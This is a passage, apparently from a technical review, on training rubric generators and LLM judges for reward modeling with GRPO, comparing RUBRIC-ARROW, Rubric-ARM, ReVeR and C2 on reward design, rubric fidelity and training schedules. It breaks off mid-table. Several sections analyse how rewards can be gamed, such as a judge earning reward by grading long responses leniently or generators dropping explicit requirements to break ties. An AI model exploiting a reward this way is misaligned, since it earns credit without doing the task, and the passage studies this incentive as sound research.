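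The judge also gets no training signal from a pair when all the gradings earn the same reward. If the preferred response scores 0.52 and 0.51 and the other scores 0.50 and 0.49, all four rewards are 1, so the advantages are zero and the judge isn't trained to widen the gap. If the judge gives the preferred response 0.1 and 0.2 and the other 0.8 and 0.9, all four rewards are 0, and the pair again has no effect on the weights. Bradley–Terry training makes its largest updates on such consistently misjudged pairs. With RUBRIC-ARROW's reward, a consistent misjudgment can change only through what the judge learns from other pairs, or through an occasional grading that differs from the rest.

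How much this matters depends on how a developer uses the scores. The general level of the scores does not affect GRPO, as explained earlier, or any choice among responses to one prompt, such as best-of-$N$ selection or constructing DPO pairs.

The relative spacing of scores matters in GRPO once a group has three different scores. Suppose a policy writes three responses that score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. Their advantages are +1.39, −0.46 and −0.93, so training discourages the middle response. If the middle response scores 0.8 instead, the order is the same, but the advantages become +0.93, +0.46 and −1.39, so training encourages it. Labels on pairs don't directly show which spacing is right.

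The level of the scores matters when a developer accepts every response above a fixed score, or pools responses to many prompts and keeps the best. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) isolated this effect by training small reward models on HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. One version learned both the rating differences between responses to a prompt and the prompt's average rating, while another learned only the differences. They then pooled the responses to 1,123 new prompts and kept the 30% that each version scored highest. At 1.7 billion parameters, the differences-only version was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%). But the responses it selected were rated 0.12 points lower on average than those the other version selected.

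Fixed thresholds also transferred poorly. For five of six published reward models, a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of a HelpSteer sample kept 46–60% of those in the later HelpSteer2 dataset.

Still, the level of a model's scores need not be arbitrary just because the training objective leaves it open. Three of those six models had learned from preference pairs alone. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the average score of separate reference responses to the same prompt. This preserves every ranking within a prompt but removes much of the difference in level between prompts. The selected responses got worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest loss was in a model trained on pairs, so its scores had evidently contained useful information about the level.

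None of the six models uses rubrics, but RUBRIC-ARROW does. Every response to a prompt there can score high under a lenient rubric and low under a demanding one. The reward cannot correct this, because it only compares responses graded under the same rubric.

One possible remedy is to compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that such comparisons produced substantially better reward models than comparisons within a prompt, especially when the responses to a prompt were similar. The labels came from another reward model instead of human annotators. RUBRIC-ARROW's formula would work for such pairs without changes, but the judge would grade the two responses under different rubrics.

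### Credit for individual verdicts

The reward also depends only on the final score, so it does not identify which verdicts were correct. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) makes this criticism of pairwise judges trained on outcomes. Every token in a rollout gets the same credit, with no direct supervision at the points where the judge chooses and weighs its criteria. The paper proposes also learning from written reasons for a preference, which an outcome reward does not use.

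A pointwise judge has the same problem. If a grading contains four correct verdicts and one false one and still beats the opposite average, GRPO reinforces all five. Errors unrelated to the label should cancel out over many pairs, but errors correlated with it will not. For example, if preferred responses in the training data tended to be longer, a judge that graded long responses leniently would earn more reward without grading any criterion more accurately.

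Margins make the credit even less direct, because they do not depend on which verdict the judge samples. The word sampled for the last criterion cannot affect the reward, so on average GRPO leaves its probability unchanged. Earlier verdicts affect the reward only through what the judge writes after them. Most of the training signal therefore goes to the explanations, and the margins change mainly because the explanations before them change.

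In the warm-up, the judge imitates verdicts written by GPT-5-mini, a commercial model. Reinforcement learning starts from this warmed-up judge, so the judge does not have to learn to apply criteria from preference labels alone.

### Rubric-ARM's reward and its format term

Rubric-ARM's pairwise judge names a winner, so Xu and colleagues can compare its answer with the label directly. Its reward has two parts:

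$$R_{\text{judge}} = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{fmt}}.$$

The accuracy term $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if the judge picks the preferred response and 0 otherwise. The format term $R_{\text{fmt}}$ rewards a complete judgment, with an explanation for every rubric criterion, an overall justification and a final decision. Without it, a judge that guessed the winner from a general impression could earn the same reward as one that checked every criterion.

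When Xu and colleagues removed the format term, average accuracy over ten benchmark scores fell from 74.8% to 72.6%. Most of the drop came from the part of RewardBench2 that tests precise instructions, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 25.6%. The other nine scores fell by about 0.6 points on average, though four of them rose slightly. The loss was smaller when they took a majority vote over five judgments. The average was 76.2% with the format term and 75.5% without it, and the scores on precise instructions were 46.2% and 43.8%. The format term seems to have made single judgments more dependable on strict requirements without making the judge much better in general.

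Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a format reward, on J1's pairwise judge, and found no noticeable improvement. Their reward checked only that the judge had put its reasoning between the correct markers, not that the reasoning addressed anything in particular. The two experiments used different models and data, so the difference in results may not come from what each reward checked.

RUBRIC-ARROW's judge reward has no format term, but its scoring rule partly serves the same purpose. The rule computes the score from a verdict on every criterion, and a judge needs more than a general impression of the response to give those verdicts. A judge can still write an explanation for each criterion without reading the response carefully, and neither system's reward detects that.

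### Pairs that differ in one criterion

The two responses in an ordinary preference pair differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference decided the label. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by starting with responses that already have a yes/no label on one criterion, such as whether the response contains a hallucination. For each one, a larger model wrote a second response to the same query, meant to have the opposite label but otherwise differ as little as possible from the first. Another model compared the two responses in both orders, and the researchers kept the pair only if both comparisons confirmed the intended labels.

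They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, for each of six criteria. They used supervised training, without reinforcement learning, on a mix of two tasks: grading a single response and choosing which of two responses meets the criterion. In the tests, the judge graded only one response at a time. The scores below are macro-$F_1$, an accuracy measure that gives both labels equal weight, averaged over the six criteria.

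| Training | Macro-$F_1$ |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Single responses only | 87.9 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Two separately trained models, merged | 86.6 |
| Single responses and pairs together | 90.4 |

The combined training scored best on all six criteria, but its lead over training on single responses in safety leakage was about the size of the variation between runs. The main comparison does not include a model trained on the newly written responses as ordinary labeled examples, so some of the 2.5-point gain may come from having more data rather than from presenting it in pairs.

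The merged model averages the weights of a model trained on single responses and one trained on pairs. Zangooei and colleagues explain why this did worse by looking at the curvature of each loss, or how steeply it rises as a weight moves away from its best value. For a single weight whose best value is $\theta_1$ for single responses and $\theta_2$ for pairs, training on both leads to approximately

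$$\theta = \frac{w h_1 \theta_1 + (1-w) h_2 \theta_2}{w h_1 + (1-w) h_2},$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the curvatures and $w$ is the share of single responses in the data. Let $\theta_1 = 0$, $\theta_2 = 1$ and $w = ½$. If the loss on single responses is nine times as curved, combined training puts the weight at 0.1, close to the best value for the task the judge will actually perform. Merging in equal parts puts it at 0.5 regardless of curvature. Pairs are most useful, on this account, if they barely disturb what the judge has learned from single responses but sharply penalise mistakes about the criterion itself.

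The low score for pairs alone does not necessarily carry over to RUBRIC-ARROW, even though its reinforcement learning stage has no labels on single responses. The low-scoring model was trained to compare two visible responses and then had to grade one, whereas RUBRIC-ARROW's judge is given one response both in training and in use. *FairJudge* (2026) addresses the same mismatch in a judge that both compares and grades, by adding GRPO rewards for consistent judgments across the two modes. The difference in data is more relevant. Zangooei and colleagues know which criterion separates their two responses, while RUBRIC-ARROW relies on its generator to write criteria that bring out whatever difference decided the label.

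## Training the rubric generator against the judge

After the judge phase, Jiang and colleagues freeze the judge and train the rubric generator. For each preference pair, the generator reads the prompt but not the responses and samples six rubrics. The judge then grades both responses under each rubric. A rubric counts as correct if the preferred response gets the higher score, and GRPO compares the six rubrics with one another.

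In the judge phase, averaging reduces the noise in the reward. In the rubric phase, the judge grades each response only once per rubric, so if it samples its explanations as it does elsewhere, a good rubric can fail by chance. With the normally distributed noise assumed in the previous section, a rubric that truly puts the preferred response one standard deviation ahead would still rank the two responses in the wrong order 24% of the time. Xu and colleagues avoid this randomness in Rubric-ARM by having their pairwise judge always pick its most probable next token during this phase. The rubric earns 1 if the judge chooses the preferred response and 0 otherwise.

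### The bonus for short rubrics

Jiang and colleagues first write the generator's reward as a ranking reward minus a penalty for long or redundant rubrics. The version they used in training only counts items. If $\bar K$ is the average number of items in the correct rubrics of a group, the reward of rubric $m$ is

$$R_m = \begin{cases} 1.1 & \text{if it is correct, no correct rubric is shorter, and } \bar K \ge 5, \\ 1 & \text{if it is correct but misses the bonus,} \\ -1 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

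Suppose the generator writes these six rubrics:

| Items | Ranks the pair correctly | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | yes | 1.1 | +0.79 |
| 5 | yes | 1 | +0.68 |
| 6 | yes | 1 | +0.68 |
| 7 | yes | 1 | +0.68 |
| 5 | no | −1 | −1.41 |
| 8 | no | −1 | −1.41 |

The bonus makes little difference here, but it matters far more when all six rubrics are correct. The shortest then earns 1.1 and the other five earn 1, and GRPO divides by the tiny standard deviation, which produces advantages of +2.24 and −0.45. A group with one correct rubric and five wrong ones produces the same two advantages. On easy pairs, GRPO therefore trains the generator only to be brief, and does so as strongly as it reinforces the only correct rubric on a hard pair.

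The pressure to shorten rubrics stops once the correct rubrics average fewer than five items. Because the limit applies to the average, a three-item rubric can still earn the bonus if the others are long enough. The generator can also shorten a rubric by merging two requirements into one item, but this makes the verdicts coarser. One of the principles in the birding example asks for clear and accurate definitions of both terms, so the judge has to mark it false if either definition is missing.

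Without the length bonus, RUBRIC-ARROW's average accuracy over ten benchmark scores fell from 73.1% to 72.3%, and from 75.6% to 74.3% with a majority vote over five runs. In single runs, three of the ten scores were higher without the bonus, although Jiang and colleagues call the drop consistent. Most of the average drop came from two scores, RewardBench's hard chat pairs (79.2% to 75.6%) and PPE-IFEval (72.6% to 69.6%). The bonus probably helps a little. Without any reinforcement learning, the average was 69.3%, so most of the improvement from reinforcement learning does not depend on the bonus.

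### Criteria that matter, or criteria that separate

The reward favours rubrics that lead one particular judge to rank two particular responses correctly, and such rubrics can omit things the task requires. Suppose a user asks for a product description in Spanish, and both responses in the pair are in Spanish. A hard rule about the language adds about the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't help rank them and may lose the rubric its length bonus. A policy later trained on this scorer might answer in English, and without the rule, the rubric would give the judge no basis for marking the answer down.

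However, the generator cannot tailor a rubric to the pair, because it is never given the responses. Its choice to include the rule on Spanish cannot depend on whether either response broke it. It can learn which kinds of criteria tend to separate the pairs in its training data. If a fair number of rejected responses ignore requests about language, it will learn to include rules about language.

The generator also adapts to what its judge can check. In the earlier college example, where the user wanted at least 15 p's, Rubric-ARM's generator wrote the same rule about the letter as ReVeR's did. But Rubric-ARM's judge has to count by reading, and it chose the response with 13 p's over the one with 16 in all six trials. In one trial, it wrote that only the response with 13 met the requirement. A generator trained against such a judge gets little reward for writing a rule about counting, even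 when the user asked for a minimum count.

Ranking more than two candidates makes the reward harder to earn by chance. *Co-ReAct* (2026) trains a generator to write rubrics describing what an AI agent's next action should cover. A separate model scores several candidate actions under the rubric, and the main reward is the rank correlation between its ranking and an expert consensus ranking. An irrelevant criterion has a 1 in 2 chance of ordering two candidates correctly, but only a 1 in 24 chance with four. A smaller reward term favors criteria that check a single fact, which would discourage the merging described above.

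Another option is to reward the content of the rubric directly. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a generator for emotional-support conversations whose rubrics also set priorities among several dimensions of support. A preference reward does not ensure that these priorities match the strategies used in the preferred response, so the paper adds a reward for ranking the dimensions in line with how often that response uses each strategy. This requires strategy labels as well as preference labels.

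### Comparing rubrics with those of experts

Rubric fidelity is how closely a generated rubric agrees with one that experts write for the same prompt. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the main benchmark for it. It has 1,147 preference pairs, and experts wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the responses. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria on which they agreed. Most rubrics have four to six yes/no questions. Some cover requirements the user didn't state, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

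To compare rubrics, a matching procedure decides whether a generated criterion means the same as an expert one. Recall is the share of expert criteria that the generated rubric covers, precision is the share of generated criteria that match an expert criterion, and $F_1$ combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

If a generated rubric has five criteria and two of them match two of the six expert criteria, precision is 40%, recall is 33% and $F_1$ is 36%.

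Fidelity matters because judges' accuracy depends on the rubric they use. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that judges were 27 percentage points more accurate with the experts' rubrics than with their own. They chose difficult pairs, often ones in which the rejected response was longer or better formatted, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pairs.

### ReVeR's generator before and after reinforcement learning

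ReVeR's generator first learned to imitate a larger model's rubrics. Liu and Wang then trained it by reinforcement learning, using GRPO on 7,118 preference pairs. They sampled five rubrics per prompt and kept the judge frozen. A rubric's reward was 1 if the preferred response scored higher, and 0 if the scores were tied, reversed or invalid. They measured accuracy and fidelity before and after the reinforcement learning.

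Average accuracy across eleven benchmark scores rose from 68.1% to 69.1%. Seven scores improved, including one for knowledge questions (59.3% to 64.4%), and four got worse, including one for staying on topic (75.3% to 69.6%). When Liu and Wang averaged five grades from the judge for each response, the gain shrank to 0.3 points (73.5% to 73.8%). They trained each model only once, so a gain of this size could come from chance differences between training runs.

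Agreement with the expert rubrics fell much more clearly. Liu and Wang sampled three rubrics for each of 419 chat prompts and 123 instruction-following prompts from RubricBench and compared them with the expert ones. They did the same for Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM.

| Generator | Chat: recall | Chat: precision | Chat: $F_1$ | Instructions: recall | Instructions: precision | Instructions: $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
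| ReVeR, imitation only | 31.1 | 37.5 | 32.1 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 46.3 |
| ReVeR, after reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 29.3 | 27.0 | 39.2 | 39.0 | 38.1 |
| Rubric-RM | 28.9 | 20.3 | 22.8 | 43.8 | 26.4 | 32.2 |
| Rubric-ARM | 25.3 | 24.2 | 23.6 | 41.0 | 31.9 | 34.9 |

ReVeR's rubrics stayed about the same length but shifted from hard rules toward principles. The share of hard rules fell from 48.2% to 37.8% on chat prompts and from 66.1% to 52.5% on instruction-following prompts. Many of the lost criteria were explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, writing in capital letters or following the rhyme scheme of a limerick, and general qualities replaced them. On chat prompts, the share of criteria containing the word "accurately" rose from 1.9% to 7.2%, while the share containing "explicitly" fell from 4.8% to 1.6%.

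Liu and Wang attribute the shift to the zero reward for ties. When two responses meet the same number of hard rules, as often happens, only the principles can separate them. On a pair that would otherwise tie, adding a principle replaces a guaranteed reward of 0 with some chance of earning 1, and it doesn't lower the reward on pairs that the hard rules already separate. Even a principle that favours the wrong response 60% of the time raises the expected reward on such a tied pair from 0 to 0.4.

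Ties did become rarer, falling from 3.5% to 0.9% of pairs on chat prompts and from 4.1% to 1.4% on instruction-following prompts. But so few pairs tied to begin with that ties alone may not account for such a large shift. A run in which ties earned half a point would test this explanation. Another possible cause is that a hard rule met by both responses earns no reward, as in the Spanish example, so training does little to preserve it.

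The drop in ties also makes the trained generator look better, because Liu and Wang count every tie as an error. On the RubricBench prompts, accuracy went from 52.7% to 52.3% on chat and from 61.0% to 62.1% on instruction following. If each tie counts as half a correct answer, accuracy falls by nearly two points on chat and stays at about 63% on instruction following. Training therefore reduced ties without making the generator better at deciding pairs. After training, principles decided 43.1% of the instruction-following pairs, up from 35.0%, but they were right in only 46.5% of those cases, compared with 77.1% for the pairs that hard rules decided.

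The loss of fidelity affected instruction following and chat differently. On instruction following, the trained version of ReVeR ranked 37.0% of pairs correctly when its rubric covered no expert criteria, 63.6% when it covered two and 72.0% when it covered three. On chat, accuracy stayed between 45% and 58% however many it covered. On prompts where $F_1$ had dropped by at least 15 points, accuracy fell from 59.8% to 55.6% for instruction following but rose from 57.7% to 60.7% for chat. These differences are weak evidence because they come from only 39 and 100 prompts, respectively, but they fit the idea that missing a criterion reduces accuracy more when the user has set definite requirements. As a training reward, the less faithful version did about as well as the original.

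### Did joint training have the same effect?

In contrast, Rubric-ARM, which Xu and colleagues trained jointly, has higher precision and $F_1$ than the separately trained Rubric-RM on both sets of prompts, but lower recall. On instruction following, Rubric-ARM has 31.9% precision and 41.0% recall, compared with 26.4% and 43.8% for Rubric-RM. This might suggest that training the generator and judge together preserves or even improves fidelity.

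But Rubric-ARM's reinforcement learning started from its own warm-up, not from Rubric-RM, so the table does not show what its generator wrote just before reinforcement learning. By contrast, the two versions of ReVeR share a starting point and a judge.

Rubric-RM also usually writes longer lists, as Xu and colleagues note, and a longer list has more chances to cover an expert criterion. Dropping the last criteria from a list can also raise precision without any better understanding of the task, because later criteria tend to be weaker. In ReVeR's chat rubrics before reinforcement learning, the first criterion matched an expert one 46.9% of the time and the fifth only 28.3%.

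The rewards differ too. Rubric-ARM's pairwise judge picks a winner even if both responses meet the same criteria, so its generator doesn't need extra principles to break ties. Its rubrics also had less fidelity to begin with, because Rubric-ARM, like Rubric-RM, started from rubrics that a larger model had written after comparing a preferred and a rejected response. ReVeR's generator learned from rubrics based on the prompt alone.

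Liu and Wang did not include RUBRIC-ARROW in this comparison, so the fidelity of its rubrics is unknown. Its margins rarely tie exactly, which should weaken the pull towards principles. But its warm-up rubrics also came from comparing responses, and its length bonus discourages criteria that both responses meet.

### How reliable are the matching scores?

Part of ReVeR's fall in fidelity may come from wording. After reinforcement learning, the share of its criteria that included an example rose from 39% to 62% for chat principles and from 18% to 34% for hard rules. Hard rules with an example matched an expert criterion 37.5% of the time, compared with 48.4% for those without one. For the prompt "how to drink water", the experts wanted a clear step-by-step structure. The matcher accepted the earlier generator's criterion that the answer be organised and easy to follow, but rejected the later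 generator's very similar criterion that the answer be clear and organised enough to follow without specialised knowledge.

The shift in the share of hard rules and the disappearance of words tied to strict requirements do not depend on the matcher, but the exact size of the drop in $F_1$ does. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) compared generated and expert rubrics for health questions in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*. Their $F_1$ scores ranged from around 0.5 to as low as 0.1, depending on how the matching model's prompt defined a match. Scores from different matchers are therefore not comparable, and even with a single matcher, a change in style can look like a change in substance.

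Skalnes and colleagues propose a test closer to what happens when a policy trains on a rubric. A model edits its own response as little as possible until it meets every criterion in the generated rubric. They then count how many expert criteria the edited response meets that the original failed. On 105 health questions, rubrics from the open model Qwen3.8-27B produced no improvement on the expert criteria, despite moderate $F_1$ scores, and those from the stronger model Opus-5 produced a small one. Edits that made a response fail the generated rubric substantially lowered its expert score. The rubrics were therefore useful for detecting worse answers but gave little guidance for improving a response. They tested only prompted models, so it remains open whether training a generator on preference pairs would help.

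### When a rubric misleads the judge

A judge can do worse with a poor rubric than with none. Kawabata and Sugawara (*C2*, 2026) trained pairwise judges with reinforcement learning and tested them on RM-Bench pairs where the rejected response has the more appealing style. They sampled five rubrics per pair from the untrained model, and GPT-5 rated each from 1 to 5 for how well it captured the prompt's intent and distinguished the preferred response from the rejected one. They kept 300 pairs with at least one good rubric (4 or 5) and one bad one (1 or 2).

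| Rubric given to the judge | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, Tulu3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Random | 62.4% | 48.3% |
| Good | 74.7% | 58.5% |
| Bad | 49.3% | 39.6% |

The random rubrics made little difference on average because large effects in both directions mostly cancelled out. The gap between good and bad rubrics is partly a result of how they were rated, since GPT-5 gave higher ratings to rubrics that favoured the right response. Still, the judges clearly followed the rubrics, including those that led them to wrong judgments.

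One of Liu and Wang's examples shows how this happens. A user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" but doesn't give an interest rate. Response A asks for the rate, while Response B assumes 3% and gets the arithmetic wrong. Rubric-ARM's generator wrote a hard rule that the response must multiply the annual amount by the number of years, though the user had not mentioned an annual amount. Neither response did this, but B at least gave a number. The judge preferred B in all six trials, whereas the experts preferred A.

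Kawabata and Sugawara's remedy is to train the judge to reject bad rubrics. They begin by measuring how each rubric changes the untrained model's judgment. For a rubric $R$, let

$$m(R) = \log P(\text{preferred response wins} \mid R) - \log P(\text{other response wins} \mid R),$$

and let $m_0$ be the same quantity without a rubric. A rubric is helpful if $m(R)$ is above both 0 and $m_0$, and misleading if it is below both. Suppose $m_0 = 0.5$, which means the model gives the preferred response a 62% chance of winning. A rubric that raises the chance to 82% is helpful, and one that lowers it to 27% is misleading. One that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the model still picks the right response. From at least 16 sampled rubrics per pair, Kawabata and Sugawara keep the most helpful and the most misleading.

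The generator then trains on these contrasting rubrics with DPO. The judge trains with GRPO. When it receives a rubric, it classifies the rubric as helpful or misleading and chooses a response. Its reward weights the choice of response at 0.6, the assessment of the rubric at 0.3 and the format at 0.1. In use, if the judge classifies a rubric as misleading, the system discards it and runs the judge again without one. The labels for both the generator and the judge come from the same frozen model, so neither one's reward depends on the current version of the other, although Kawabata and Sugawara describe this as joint training.

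With Qwen3-8B, C2 averaged 78.5% over four benchmarks. A judge trained on the same preferences without rubrics averaged 74.7%. With rubrics from the untrained model, this judge averaged 75.6%, and with rubrics from a model four times as large it averaged 78.4%, about the same as C2. With the weaker Tulu3-8B, C2 averaged 58.3%, which was better than the judge without rubrics (55.0%) but far below the judge with the larger model's rubrics (70.4%).

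C2's main benefit is robustness to bad rubrics. When Kawabata and Sugawara changed the mix from 90% good rubrics to 90% bad ones, the ordinary Qwen3-8B judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell from 76% to 70%. Removing parts of the system had smaller effects. Its average across three benchmarks fell from 83.5% to 82.0% without the generator's training, and to 81.2% with an ordinary judge in place of the critical one. Learning to reject bad rubrics therefore helped slightly more than learning to write better ones.

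C2's generator also learned to write more specific rubrics, whereas ReVeR's learned to write more generic ones. In a blind check of 80 rubrics from each version, the share that relied only on vague criteria fell from 33.8% to 5.0%, and the share that missed an important requirement fell from 21.3% to 10.0%. However, the share that demanded more than the prompt required rose from 12.5% to 18.8%. The difference in training may explain why C2's rubrics became more specific and ReVeR's more generic. ReVeR's reward gives full credit to any rubric that leads to the correct ranking of the pair, however generic. In C2, a rubric has to improve on the judgment the model would make without it, and a vague rubric seldom changes that judgment much.

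However, C2's generator reads both responses before it writes the rubric, so it can aim its criteria at their differences. Its judge is also pairwise. The process takes about 2.4 times as long as judging without a rubric. A pointwise scorer needs one rubric that applies to every response to a prompt, including responses that do not exist yet. The scorer could still learn to reject bad rubrics, but it would have to decide once per prompt, because scores given with the rubric would not be comparable to scores given without it.

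## Alternating between judge and generator

The scorer needs both a trained judge and a trained generator, but each training phase updates only one of them. Jiang and colleagues therefore alternate between the two phases, following a schedule that Xu and colleagues introduced for Rubric-ARM.

### Why not update both at once?

Xu and colleagues argue that training the generator and judge simultaneously is unstable because each model's target keeps moving. Suppose the generator writes a rule about how often a letter must appear, the judge miscounts, and the rubric earns a reward of −1. GRPO then makes such rules less probable. If the judge learns to count a few hundred steps later, the generator may already have stopped writing the rules that would now help. Likewise, the judge may learn to apply one style of rubric while the generator moves on to another. Freezing one model gives the other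 a fixed target.

Neither team tested simultaneous updates, so the instability is still a hypothesis. Some related systems switch much more often. *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates a rubric generator and then a policy within every training step, so that each trains against the other's latest behaviour. *ARCO* (2026) updates a rubric model and a policy on the same batch of rollouts. *EvoLM* (2026) switches between generator and policy every $K$ steps and treats $K$ as a setting to tune. Longer phases keep the training target stable, but the frozen model falls further behind the one being trained. All three systems pair the generator with a policy instead of a trainable judge, so they don't show which schedule is best for training a generator with a judge.

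### The full loop

RUBRIC-ARROW's training runs as follows:

1. **Warm-up.** Fine-tune one copy of Qwen-3-8B to imitate existing rubrics and another to imitate existing verdicts.
2. **Split.** Divide the preference pairs into three equal parts that have no pairs in common.
3. **Judge phase.** Take the first part. Have the current generator write one rubric for each pair, and train the judge with GRPO on those rubrics.
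4. **Generator phase.** Freeze the new judge. On the same part of the data, train the generator with GRPO to write rubrics under which this judge ranks the pairs correctly.
5. **Repeat** steps 3 and 4 with the second part, then with the third.

If $\theta_j^t$ and $\theta_r^t$ are the weights of the judge and the rubric generator after round $t$, and $D_t$ is that round's data, then

$$\theta_j^{t} = \text{GRPO}(\theta_j^{t-1};\ \theta_r^{t-1}, D_t), \qquad \theta_r^{t} = \text{GRPO}(\theta_r^{t-1};\ \theta_j^{t}, D_t).$$

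In each round, the judge trains on rubrics from the previous round's generator, and the generator then trains against the current round's judge. The loop ends with a generator phase, so the final judge never trains on the final generator's rubrics.

Each round uses new pairs, but both phases of a round use the same ones. When the generator phase begins, the judge has already been rewarded for ranking these pairs correctly. It may therefore rank some of them correctly even with a poor rubric, and the generator would then be rewarded for that rubric. Each phase makes only one pass over its data at a low learning rate, which limits memorisation. Giving the two phases different pairs would avoid the problem but leave less data for each.

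### What the warm-up depends on

The warm-up rubrics come from OpenRubrics, the dataset that Liu and colleagues built for Rubric-RM. They gave GPT-4.1-mini a prompt and two responses, told it which response was preferred, and asked for a rubric. The model had to take the hard rules from the prompt and derive the principles from the differences between the responses, without mentioning topic-specific details. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite then compared the two responses using the rubric, and Liu and colleagues kept the rubric only if the verdict matched the label.

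Jiang and colleagues used these rubrics unchanged. They had GPT-5-mini grade each response on every criterion and kept only the pairs in which the preferred response scored higher. They then trained both models on these pairs.

This filter removes every pair on which GPT-5-mini disagreed with the label or gave a tie, so the warm-up data contain a larger share of easy pairs than the original dataset. The filter checks only the ranking, which can be right even when some verdicts are wrong, so the accuracy of individual verdicts depends mostly on GPT-5-mini.

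Jiang and colleagues state that their reinforcement learning uses only preference data. This is true, since that stage needs no new rubrics or verdicts from a commercial model, but three commercial models influenced the warm-up that precedes it. An untrained Qwen-3-8B given the same two tasks had an average accuracy of 57.3%. This rose to 69.3% after the warm-up and 73.1% after reinforcement learning, so about three quarters of the improvement came from the warm-up.

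Some of the preference labels come from AI scores or automatic checks rather than human judgments. For prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses scored by AI, Liu and colleagues took the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. For a set of synthetic instructions, the preferred response is one that passes every automatic check. A developer with the warmed-up models can continue training on new preference pairs without paying for more commercial labels.

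### Rubrics as hidden variables

A preference dataset records which response won but not the criteria behind the choice. Xu and colleagues treat the rubric as a latent variable, meaning a quantity that helps to explain the data but does not appear in them. For Rubric-ARM, the probability of recovering the label $o^*$ is then an average over all the rubrics the generator might write:

$$J(\theta_r, \theta_j) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_R \pi_r(R \mid x)\; p_j(o^* \mid x, y_1, y_2, R)\right].$$

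Here $\pi_r$ is the generator's probability of writing rubric $R$, and $p_j$ is the judge's probability of naming the preferred response under it.

The Rubric-ARM paper compares the alternation to expectation-maximisation (EM), a 1977 method for fitting models with latent variables. For example, a list of heights might mix two groups of people without recording who belongs to which. EM estimates how likely each person is to belong to each group (the E-step), recomputes each group's average height from those estimates (the M-step), and repeats. The generator phase resembles the E-step because it shifts probability towards rubrics that explain the labels. The judge phase resembles the M-step because it improves the judge under the current rubrics.

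The alternation only loosely resembles EM. Suppose the generator is equally likely to write either of two rubrics, and the judge recovers the label 90% of the time under one and 60% under the other. An exact E-step would give the rubrics probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, in proportion to how well each explains the label, whereas maximising $J$ would put all the probability on the better one. An exact E-step would also use the responses and the label, but the generator is given only the prompt. EM's guarantee that the fit never gets worse therefore does not apply.

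The shared objective gives a simpler guarantee. If each phase really increases $J$, so does a full cycle:

$$J(\theta_r^{0}, \theta_j^{0}) \le J(\theta_r^{0}, \theta_j^{1}) \le J(\theta_r^{1}, \theta_j^{1}).$$

In practice, Rubric-ARM follows this only approximately. The judge's reward includes the format term, and the generator's reward comes from the judge's single most probable judgment rather than from its average accuracy. The updates are also noisy, and each round uses new data.

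Even exact alternation can stall when improving $J$ requires both models to change together. If the judge cannot count, the generator gets little reward for writing counting rules, and without those rules the judge isn't trained to count. Random sampling reduces this problem because the generator will occasionally write a counting rule and the judge will occasionally apply it correctly.

### The variance argument for training the judge first

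Reinforcement learning uses samples to estimate the gradient, which determines how to change a model's weights. Xu and colleagues argue that early in training this estimate varies more from sample to sample for the generator than for the judge, so the judge should train first and provide a stable reward.

Their analysis uses the simplest estimate, which multiplies the reward by $u$, the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled output. Let $p(R)$ be the probability that the judge is right under rubric $R$. If the judge trains on one reused rubric $\bar R$, the variance of its estimate is

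$$\text{Var}(g_{\text{judge}} \mid \bar R) = p(\bar R)\big(1 - p(\bar R)\big)\,\|u_j\|^2.$$

For the generator, it is

$$\text{Var}(g_{\text{gen}}) = \mathbb{E}\big[p(R)(1-p(R))\,\|u_r\|^2\big] + \text{Var}\big(p(R)\,u_r\big).$$

The first term comes from the judge's unpredictability under a given rubric, and the second from differences among the sampled rubrics. The theorem states that the generator's variance is larger than the judge's, on average over the reused rubrics. It relies on the assumption that

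$$\frac{\|u_r\|}{\|u_j\|} > \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{1-p+C_1 p}}, \qquad C_1 = \frac{\text{Var}(p\,u_r)}{\mathbb{E}\big[p^2\|u_r\|^2\big]}.$$

If $p = 0.7$ and $C_1 = 0.5$, the generator's gradient must be at least 68% as long as the judge's.

This assumption nearly contains the conclusion. Subtracting the two variances and substituting $C_1$ leaves an average over rubrics of a quantity that is positive exactly when the inequality holds. The theorem therefore holds if the gradients have the right relative sizes, which Xu and colleagues did not measure. They consider the condition mild because rubrics and judgments have similar lengths. But $u_r$ covers the whole rubric, while $u_j$ covers only the final verdict, with the judge's explanation held fixed, so the judge's formula omits the variation from sampling that explanation.

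Reusing one rubric also removes variance by construction. A different rubric would give the judge a different gradient, which would add a term $\text{Var}(p\,u_j)$, the counterpart of the generator's second term. The comparison counts variation across rubrics for the generator but not for the judge. Reuse also doesn't make the rubric more representative, so if the rubric is poor, the judge gets the same misleading input each time.

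Finally, the analysis leaves out the baseline. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and this can reverse the result. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time under every rubric, so the generator has nothing to learn. Suppose also that the gradients for a rubric and for the correct verdict both have length 1. The variances are then:

| | Raw reward | Reward minus the average of 0.8 |
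|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.16 | 1.44 |
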